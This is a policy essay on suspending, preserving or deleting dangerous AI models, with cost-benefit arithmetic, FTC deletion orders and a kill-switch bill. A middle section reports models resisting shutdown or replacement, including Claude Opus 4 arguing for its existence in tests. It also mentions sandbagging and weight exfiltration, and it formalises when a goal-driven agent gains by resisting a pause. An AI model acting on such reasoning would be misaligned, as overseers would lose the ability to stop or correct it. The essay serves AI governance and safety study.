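The effect of substitutes depends on who uses them. Passengers who could not fly on the 737 MAX mostly flew on aircraft with better safety records, so the grounding made them safer. Customers of a suspended AI model are in a similar position if they fall back on a weaker but well-tested one. A misuser who already has an account with an equally capable rival may be able to get around the suspension, as a gun buyer may be able to get around a waiting period by going to a nearby state without one.

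The risk of a race to resume service depends partly on the number of actors. In 1991, two governments could reassure each other within a week. Several AI companies now compete closely, and if they all suspended their models over the same danger, the first to return could take customers from the rest. Losing that race would do far less harm than losing a nuclear one, but companies may also be less afraid to start it. A good fallback service could serve some of the same purpose as the submarines in Blair and colleagues' plan, because a company that keeps its customers during a suspension has less to lose by waiting.

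Suspending a model or delaying its redeployment would not restrain people who already hold a published or stolen copy, just as a waiting period on new gun purchases makes no difference to someone who already keeps a gun at home.

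## Why keep a dangerous model instead of deleting it?

A developer that holds every copy of a dangerous model can delete them all or store them. Storing them lets the developer study the model, repair it and perhaps return it to service, but a thief could take a copy that nobody could get back. Some people therefore think deletion is the only adequate response to the most dangerous models.

### The case for deletion

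The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, argues against Anthropic's November 2025 promise to keep the weights of every model it releases. He imagines Anthropic discovering that a Claude model already in service for some time is extremely good at building biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself. Tests before release can miss such abilities, particularly if a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic would have to shut the model down quickly. Haggstrom thinks that if the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights afterwards may be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out of the company.

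A model in storage cannot copy itself, because it isn't running. Other AI systems inside the company might copy it, though, and investigators who run it for tests would give it a chance to escape. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, so nobody can estimate the danger from experience.

People can also misuse stored weights without stealing them. A government could seize them or order the developer to run the model for its army. The developer's own staff could use the model without telling anyone, since outsiders see only the public service. OpenAI, for example, had resumed using its long-running model internally several weeks before it published its account of the suspension.

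These dangers last as long as the files exist. In the earlier illustration, the residual risk of a suspended system was 0.002 a month, a tenth of the risk of running it. Over ten years that adds up to 0.24, the same total hazard as running the unrepaired system for a year.

The owner may also give in to pressure to bring a popular model back. Haggstrom recalls that OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after a public outcry. The model's flattery had led to a rollback that April. OpenAI had not retired it for being dangerous, so the decision to restore it was easy. But if OpenAI had deleted the weights, it could not have restored the model so quickly.

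Pressure to redeploy a suspended model probably fades with time if the model is an ordinary product, because customers find replacements and newer models overtake it. But the pressure could grow, as supporters of deletion might expect, if a war or a commercial crisis made the model valuable again, or if the people who remembered why the company withdrew it had left.

### Where authorities have ordered deletion

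To delete a model, a developer has to find every copy. Engineers save intermediate versions during training, and a late one may be almost as capable as the finished model. There may also be backups in several places, copies at partner companies, and smaller models trained on the large model's answers. An ordinary delete command often removes only the record of where a file is, so the developer also has to overwrite the data or destroy the drives. If every copy is encrypted, the developer can make them all useless in seconds by destroying the key, but this doesn't work if even one unencrypted copy exists.

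The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made several companies delete models. The best-documented case involved Everalbum, a Californian company that ran a photo-storage app named Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop facial recognition, which it sold to other businesses.

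Everalbum settled in January 2021 without admitting the allegations, and the order became final that May. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with facial data from the app's users. The company had to confirm the destruction under penalty of perjury. Officials could demand records and interview staff, but the order did not require anyone to search the company's servers for surviving copies.

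*Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), by the law firm Mintz, explains the reasoning behind such orders. A company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it builds with them. The FTC issued the first order in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users. After Everalbum, it issued orders against WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, the education company Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payments company Alipay to destroy a model that used people's personal information to score them (PIPC, 2025).

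The Rite Aid case, from December 2023, is the closest to a safety measure. The FTC alleged that the company's facial recognition had wrongly identified customers as criminals, which led to store bans and police reports. It required Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to delete theirs. But the danger came from a system that worked badly, and none of these regulators was trying to remove a model because it was too capable.

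The FTC may now be less willing to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called deletions "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion.

### What a deletion leaves behind

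Everalbum had replaced its face-recognition technology before the FTC announced the order to delete it. The company, which traded as Paravision and later took that name, told Biometric Update that it had released a new model in September 2020 without using data from Ever users. In its compliance report a year after the order, Paravision confirmed the deletions and wrote that its technology ranked among the best in the world in independent tests. It had trained that technology on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers.

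When Paravision closed the Ever app in 2020, it credited the accuracy of its face recognition to its expertise in deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. The company had an interest in playing down how much it owed to its users' photos, but how quickly it replaced the deleted models supports its claim. Deletion stopped Everalbum from profiting from those photos, as the FTC intended, but it did not deprive the company of accurate face recognition.

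An AI company that deletes a dangerous model is in the same position unless it also destroys the training data and other assets, as O'Brien and colleagues' definition of decommissioning requires. Even then, the staff would remember which methods worked and which experiments had wasted money, and rivals would know that such a model is possible.

Copies may survive at other companies too. In 2014, OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai also said it had not shared the data with third parties. But it did not disclose how long it had used the models, and it is unknown whether models derived from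 them persist elsewhere.

A hidden copy would defeat deletion just as it would defeat locked storage. But deletion makes a hidden copy easier to recognise, because nobody has a legitimate reason to run a model that is supposed to be gone. If the developer keeps the weights for research, staff who want to misuse the model can claim to be testing it.

### How much time deletion buys

A developer that deleted a model but kept the data and code could start training a similar one at once and finish within weeks or months. Other groups would have to wait until they could afford it. Suppose the model cost $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. Matching it would cost about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and less than $4 million after three. A group with $10 million could train an equivalent soon after the second year.

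A threefold annual fall is close to a published but uncertain estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to the $100 million model, assuming that cost falls in proportion to computing.

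| Time for the cost to halve | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $19 million | $3.6 million | 1.4 years |
| 8 months | $35 million | $12.5 million | 2.2 years |
| 14 months | $55 million | $30 million | 3.9 years |

The true rate could lie outside this range. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the cost of an ability such as finding software flaws may fall faster or more slowly. Their data end in 2023, before developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning. Cheaper chips would speed the fall in cost, while a chip shortage would slow it. The calculation leaves out salaries and failed experiments, which would cost a newcomer more than the original developer.

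As equivalent models become cheaper to build, stored weights become less worth stealing, which also weakens the case for deletion. If the residual risk of 0.002 a month falls to a third of its level each year, the total over many years is only about 0.036. That gives a 3.5 per cent chance of harm, compared with 21.3 per cent over ten years at a constant rate. Two-thirds of the smaller total comes in the first year.

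As a compromise, a reader of Haggstrom's post proposed that researchers study the dangerous model in a secure facility with no network connection, then delete it on a set date. On these numbers, deleting the model after a year would avoid only a third of the storage risk, while deleting it after three months would avoid about five-sixths. Investigators would therefore have to work quickly, and the facility would have to protect the weights in the meantime. A later deletion date would do more good if other groups were unlikely to catch up, or if the danger came from something unusual about this model that they would not reproduce.

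### Reasons to keep the weights

Investigators need the weights to find out why a model misbehaved. OpenAI could replay its long-running model's failures because it still had the model. With only the written records, it could have seen what the model did but not tested whether the new safeguards would catch the same behavior. Even the Everalbum order let the company keep material that the law required as evidence, if it told the FTC and deleted the material within 30 days after the legal requirement ended. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require preservation.

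Keeping the weights also lets the developer repair the model. Fable 5 was back in service within three weeks, but Anthropic would have had to train it again if immediate deletion had been required. Being able to restore a model matters most when the alarm proves false or exaggerated, as Anthropic maintains it was in June. Officials might also hesitate to order a stop if it meant destroying a product worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a deletion rule could lead to fewer or later stops.

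Deletion and theft are both irreversible, so the earlier argument for keeping options open does not settle whether to preserve a model, even though a developer can still delete a stored model later. With the falling risk above, a theft or other misuse that would cause $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of about $35 million, well below the $100 million needed to train the model again. If the damage would be $10 billion, the expected cost is about $350 million. Leaving aside what investigators might learn, deletion becomes cheaper once the possible damage exceeds about $3 billion, and a model that could help someone start a pandemic could cause far more than that.

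In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason is that some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and another is that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic also cites safety, because some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Its most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

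Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic then introduced both. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) reports that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

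Storage may do little for a model's welfare. *Model weight preservation*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, calls the promise to preserve weights a good precedent but doubts that it directly benefits the models. If a model has experiences, it presumably has them while it is running, so storage may not benefit it unless someone runs it again. Preservation at least allows people to do that if they later conclude that models have interests.

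Haggstrom accepts that these reasons together make a considerable case for preservation, but he objects that the promise makes no exception for a model that proves extremely dangerous. The promise also lasts only as long as the company, so it doesn't cover who would guard the weights after a bankruptcy. Anthropic could meet Haggstrom's objection by keeping models in general while reserving the right to delete one under stated conditions, but a model that expected to meet those conditions would have less reason to trust the promise.

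### Does an expected return make a model easier to stop?

Anthropic's safety argument assumes that models object less to retirement if it does not destroy them. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline and replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but behaved in ways Anthropic found concerning when the scenario offered no ethical options. Haggstrom considers it a mistake to make policy around such behaviour. If people have to avoid provoking an AI system, he argues, they should never have built and deployed it. That is a good reason not to deploy the next such model, but a developer that already has one still needs to know what makes that model easier to stop.

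"The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes an agent that has reason to let people switch it off. The agent is considering an action and can carry it out, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Its goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a well-informed person will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6.

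The agent's reason to defer depends on how uncertain it is about the action and how much it trusts the person's judgment. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting. In the example, acting at once is better if the person decides wrongly more than 40 per cent of the time. The agent also has to share the person's aims, and most of the worry about dangerous models is that they may not share them.

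The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers agents without that helpful uncertainty. His shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. According to Perez, Thornley proved three theorems showing that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions of rational choice will often try to control the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. More patient agents are worse in this respect because they will accept a loss now to protect what they could achieve later.

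Such an agent loses less by being stopped if it is promised a return to operation. Let V be the value the agent places on all its future operation, and let δ be its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next month relative to this one. An agent with δ = 0.9 values a result next month at 90 per cent of the same result now. If the agent is deleted, it loses V. If it is paused for T months and everything then continues as before, its future is worth δ^T·V, so it loses (1 − δ^T)·V.

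In the table, the agent values each month of operation equally apart from discounting, and the losses are in units of one month's operation.

| Discount factor per month | Loss from deletion | Loss from a one-month pause | Loss from a twelve-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 11.4 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

The promise of return matters most to the patient agents that worry Thornley. An agent with δ = 0.99 loses almost nine times as much from deletion as from a year's pause, while an agent with δ = 0.5 loses practically the same amount from either. An agent that has to finish a task by tonight may care nothing about next month, so the promise would not reassure it. In experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, which Perez cites, unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist shutdown.

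Expecting to return also gives an agent something to lose by resisting. Suppose resistance succeeds with probability p, and the developer deletes the agent if it fails. An agent that faces deletion anyway gains from any chance of success. An agent that faces a pause does better to comply unless p exceeds δ^T, which is about 89 per cent for a monthly discount factor of δ = 0.99 and a pause of a year. This deterrent works only if the developer is willing to delete models that resist, which Anthropic's promise rules out for the models it covers.

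The agent also has to believe the promise. If it thinks it will return only with probability r, its expected loss rises to (1 − r·δ^T)·V. At r = 0.5, it expects to lose more than half of V, however short the pause is. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights so it could make the models available again, but has not promised to run them. A model that cares about acting in the world could reasonably think r is small.

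For the agent, suspension loses most of its advantage over deletion if the developer intends to change the agent's goals before its return, because the agent judges the future by its present goals. If the changed model would achieve only a fraction g of what the agent now values, the loss from suspension becomes (1 − r·g·δ^T)·V. When g is zero, the agent loses as much as it would from deletion. If the changed model would work against the old goals, g is negative and the agent would prefer deletion.

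How much the promise of return reassures a model depends on the kind of repair. Anthropic added a separate classifier to Fable 5, which could block some of the model's actions without altering its goals. OpenAI retrained its long-running model to retain its instructions better, and a model that wanted to ignore its instructions would have reason to resist that. A model whose goals are dangerous most needs stopping, but it also needs the deepest changes, so the promise of return reassures it least. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 4 objected more strongly when its replacement would not share its values, and storing its old weights would not remove that objection.

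These formulas describe an idealised agent, and today's models may not have stable goals or discount factors. Anthropic did not report testing whether its promise makes models less likely to resist shutdown. A developer could test this by repeating the same shutdown scenario and telling the model in different runs that it will be deleted, stored indefinitely, returned unchanged after a month, or retrained and then returned. If resistance fell only when the model expected to return unchanged, that would support the argument, though a model that recognised the test might hide its reaction.

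Repeated suspensions could also teach a model to seek or avoid them. Perez cites a result by Orseau and Armstrong that an agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn to do either when it is interrupted, and that only some training methods prevent this. He also cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty can always deter an agent from disobeying a stop command, because a large enough reward for the task would outweigh it. A promise of redeployment also lowers the agent's gain from resisting by only a finite amount, so it cannot replace controls outside the model.

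## What does a suspension cost, and when is it worth the cost?

A developer that keeps a model's weights can end a suspension, but customers will still have lost work in the meantime. Some losses also fall on people who never used the model, such as the customers of a bank whose security team relied on it. Whether a suspension is worthwhile depends on how large these losses are and how likely the danger is to be real.

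### What the June suspension cost

Neither Anthropic nor its customers seem to have published a measured loss from the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. In NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, the head of the Indian security company Indusface called the suspension "an operational shock", and other business leaders warned that fraud checks and customer service could fail in the same way. None of them gave a figure for the loss or described a particular failure.

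The losses from suspending Fable 5 were probably modest, because the model had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed in service. Developers in India had barely begun experimenting with Fable 5, according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*. The same order against a model that had run hospital or banking software for a year would do far more damage. Stopping that model abruptly would add to the damage, as an abrupt shutdown can in a chemical plant.

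Individual subscribers lost money too. Many had upgraded their accounts to try Fable 5, according to the Vietnamese report *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* (VTC News). Anthropic offered partial refunds only to people who had bought or upgraded between 9 and 14 June, and some Americans wrote on forums that they had received nothing. Customers in the European Union, who have 14 days to cancel a digital service, had more success getting refunds.

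Anthropic's loss from the suspension is hard to find in its accounts. Its prospectus for a public share sale lists the suspension among government actions that could recur and hurt its reputation, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for the loss. Revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 per cent more than in the second (thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The third-quarter figures imply that the whole company earned about $127 million a day in revenue in the second quarter, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. The suspension can have cost only part of that, since customers could keep using the other models.

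thezvi considers 45 per cent slow by Anthropic's standards, but he blames unpopular models, competition from OpenAI's Astra and Fable 5's rules on data retention. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a policy that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) admits "carries real costs". If thezvi is right, a safeguard on the running service may have cost the company more than the suspension did.

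The only estimate of the financial effect seems to be a forecast, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), which compares one forecaster's predictions before and after the government's order. Expected annual revenue for May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the chance of an IPO by that month fell from about 88 to 78 per cent, and the low-end estimate of Anthropic's value after the IPO fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. That estimate recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. On this forecast, investors had less to fear from a few weeks offline than from the possibility of a long or repeated suspension.

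The security experts who asked the government to withdraw the order worried more about lost defensive work. They complained in an open letter that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" (The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*). Nearly 150 security leaders signed the letter, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that such orders bind defenders but not attackers.

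Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that experts supporting Anthropic also argued that Fable was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, defenders could do much the same work with other models and lost little when Fable went offline. Losing Mythos 5 was more serious because its users were vetted defenders, but nobody has published a count of the flaws they would have fixed while it was offline.

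The people who decide on a suspension rarely suffer all the losses it causes. A developer loses revenue when it suspends a system, while much of the harm from leaving the system on falls on strangers, so the developer may wait too long. Officials with the power to order a suspension lose no revenue by doing so but will be blamed if a disaster follows inaction, so they may act too readily.

### How likely must the danger be?

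Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, H the harm that a suspension would avert if it is, and C the cost of the suspension. Suspending the system is worthwhile on average if:

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H

Suppose the harm to be prevented, H, is $1 billion. A pause that costs $10 million is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1 per cent chance of being true. Permanently withdrawing the system, at a cost of $500 million, is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50 per cent. A reversible pause can therefore be justified on weaker evidence, and so earlier, than a permanent withdrawal.

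The 1 per cent figure is a best case because it assumes the pause averts the whole harm and repair is cheap. The table relaxes those assumptions.

| What happens | Calculation ($ million) | Lowest probability that justifies acting |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent withdrawal | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Pause, followed by a cheap repair | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Pause, but half of the harm moves to other systems | 10 / 500 | 2% |
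| Pause, then permanent withdrawal if the alarm proves true | 10 / (1,000 − 500) | 2% |
| Pause that also costs defenders $30 million in lost protection | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |

All four versions of the pause still need much less evidence than permanent withdrawal does. But if the system returns unchanged and does the same harm a month later, H is zero, and no probability is high enough to justify the pause.

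People may disagree far more about p than about the cost. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two accounts of the Fable 5 bypass. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic called it minor. If we assume that the suspension cost $100 million and that a serious bypass would have caused $1 billion in damage, the suspension was worth its cost only if the bypass was more than 10 per cent likely to be serious. Officials who believed Sacks would have put the probability well above 10 per cent, and those who believed Anthropic would have put it well below.

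### When most alarms are false

Anthropic objected that requiring every company to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It argued that every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. If so, finding one does little to show which models are dangerous. 0DIN counted far fewer known jailbreaks for Fable 5 than for the two older Anthropic models that stayed in service.

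Even a fairly accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if real dangers are rare. Suppose that a serious danger arises in one week out of 1,000, and that a monitor detects 90 per cent of these dangers but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary weeks. Only about 1.8 per cent of its alarms are true, so an operator who responds to every alarm will pause the system about 56.5 times for each real danger caught. If each pause costs $10 million and each danger caught would have done $1 billion of harm, the operator spends about $565 million to avert that harm, and the policy is worthwhile. If the interruptions drive customers away and the cost of each pause doubles, the total rises to $1.13 billion, which is more than the harm averted.

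People also learn to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. Suppose that each false alarm makes staff one percentage point less likely to respond to a later real one, and that responding would avert $1 billion of harm. Each false alarm then costs an additional $10 million, as much as the pause itself, and the threshold for pausing rises from 1 to about 2 per cent.

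Better assessment would help more than a higher threshold, because it reduces false alarms without missing more real dangers. In the example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce the number of pauses for each real danger from 56 to 12. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses a case for building governments' institutional capacity while the risks of AI are still uncertain. Before acting, or soon afterwards, officials with their own skilled evaluators could check a company's claim that a bypass is harmless.

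False alarms at least show customers where they are vulnerable. After the June suspension, the head of the Indian technology company AppSquadz advised businesses to list the work that depends on AI and to build software that can switch between suppliers. Companies that follow this advice will lose less in the next suspension.

### The fear of political misuse

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that kill switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who may use the switches, what they would shut off and when that is justified. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act names the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But all three serve the same president, so they offer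 little protection if the president wants an order for political reasons.

Rozenshtein thinks the June order had a plausible legal basis but no clear standard. Export law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. He writes that it is far from clear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

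The order showed signs of a political motive. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also cites a report that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But he was writing three days after the order, and later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which makes it less likely that officials were only punishing Anthropic. Even so, an official who can take a company's best product off the market while it prepares to sell shares has great leverage over it in any other dispute.

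Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, fears that any government kill switch for a communications technology could be abused. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports that a proposed "internet kill switch" failed after 2010, partly because critics thought it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure.

Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety". Once a law sets a minimum, companies may settle for meeting it instead of competing to be safer. A company could point to its working off-switch and spend less on preventing emergencies. How much this matters depends on how far companies already differ. Anthropic says it doubled its safeguards staff in the month before it released Fable 5, which no shutdown law would have required. A legal minimum might tempt a company like that to do less, but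 it could also force a careless company to do more. OpenAI's failure to act on its early warnings in June and July suggests that competition alone does not raise every company to a good standard.

Lieu replies that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, so the government needs clear authority before a catastrophe. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article on his website, calls the summer's break-ins "warning shots" and argues that companies can keep developing products under such a law. The incidents support having a way to stop a system, but they do not show that a minister should decide when to use it. Hugging Face's own staff stopped the July intrusion, and Thierer doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop one.

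Supporters of the bill have a better answer to the charge of political misuse. The bill limits orders to defined incidents and lets companies go to court, whereas the Commerce Department needed only a letter in June. But unless the bill also restricted the use of export controls, an official could use that easier power instead. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for switching off leading models. Anthropic's chief executive had asked for something similar days before the order, including outside assessment of the danger and protection against favouritism.

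### Does an off-switch encourage risky releases?

A developer that can withdraw a model may take more risk in releasing it. Suppose a developer would earn $5 million by releasing a model a month early and lose $100 million in a disaster. Early release is profitable on average if the chance of disaster is below 5 per cent. If an off-switch cuts the damage by four-fifths, the developer would lose only $20 million and could accept a chance of disaster of up to 25 per cent. At that limit, a disaster is five times as likely but does one-fifth of the damage, so the public is no safer than before. If the developer is wrong and the switch only halves the damage, expected harm is two and a half times as high as at the old 5 per cent limit. The most worrying case is therefore a developer that overestimates how much its off-switch would reduce the damage.

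Giving the government the power to suspend a model could have the opposite effect, because the developer would then fear a shutdown. Fortune (2026) suggested in June that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, since a similar order could cost it billions. That fear might lead to more careful testing, but it could also discourage companies from reporting the weaknesses they find.

To test the claim, researchers would need to compare how companies behave with and without an off-switch. They could look for shorter testing before release, more withdrawals afterwards, or internal documents that cite the switch as a reason to approve a doubtful model. If the AI Kill Switch Act became law, they could compare companies just above and just below its revenue threshold, though very few companies would be that close to it.

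No such comparison seems to exist for AI, and the bill has not had a chance to change developers' behaviour. We can learn little from past behaviour, because every developer that hosts its own model has always been able to switch it off. Developers of open-weight models cannot recall their releases, but they differ from those that host their own models in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

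Anthropic's June statement shows that the company knew Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect and relied partly on monitoring after release to "quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks". But Anthropic also made those safeguards stricter than those on any earlier model, so this reliance is not evidence that it took more risk overall.

### Narrower and shorter suspensions

A narrower measure costs less but prevents less harm. Suppose blocking only a model's cybersecurity functions would cost $1 million and avert $600 million of the $1 billion in harm. The block is worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 0.17 per cent chance of being true. Suspending the whole system would cost another $9 million and avert another $400 million, so the extra step is worthwhile only if that chance is above 2.25 per cent. If the chance is between those two figures, the operator should choose the narrower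 measure.

But the operator has to know which function is dangerous and be able to separate it from the rest. The June order was narrowly written but became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A company that wants to avoid this has to collect more information about its users in advance, which reduces their privacy. Rozenshtein also points out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem. An exception for repair work would avoid that, but it would leave more people with access to the model.

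Narrow measures can also become expensive if they last. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 flags more harmless coding requests for as long as the model is in service. If such a filter costs users $1 million a month in wasted time, within a year it will have cost more than a $10 million pause.

A time limit reduces the fear of an endless suspension. On 18 June, FutureSearch's central estimate for Fable 5's return was 22 July, but its range extended to the end of January 2027. Customers facing such uncertainty may sign long contracts with a rival, while a 14-day limit would give them a reason to wait. However, attackers would also know when to come back, and the repair might take longer than 14 days.

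Quick review reduces the cost of false alarms. Suppose that a pause costs $500,000 a day and normally lasts 20 days. A panel reviews each pause after two days and correctly ends 80 per cent of those based on false alarms. The average false alarm then costs $2.8 million instead of $10 million. But the panel also wrongly releases one in ten dangerous systems, which causes an average of $100 million in additional harm per true alarm. On these numbers, the review is worthwhile only if the alarm has less than about a 7 per cent chance of being true. When the chance is higher, the panel should require more evidence before it ends a pause.

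The panel should usually review a suspension after it takes effect. Reviewing it first would prevent some false alarms from affecting customers, but an agent that can copy and publish a database in 20 minutes would finish long before the panel met.
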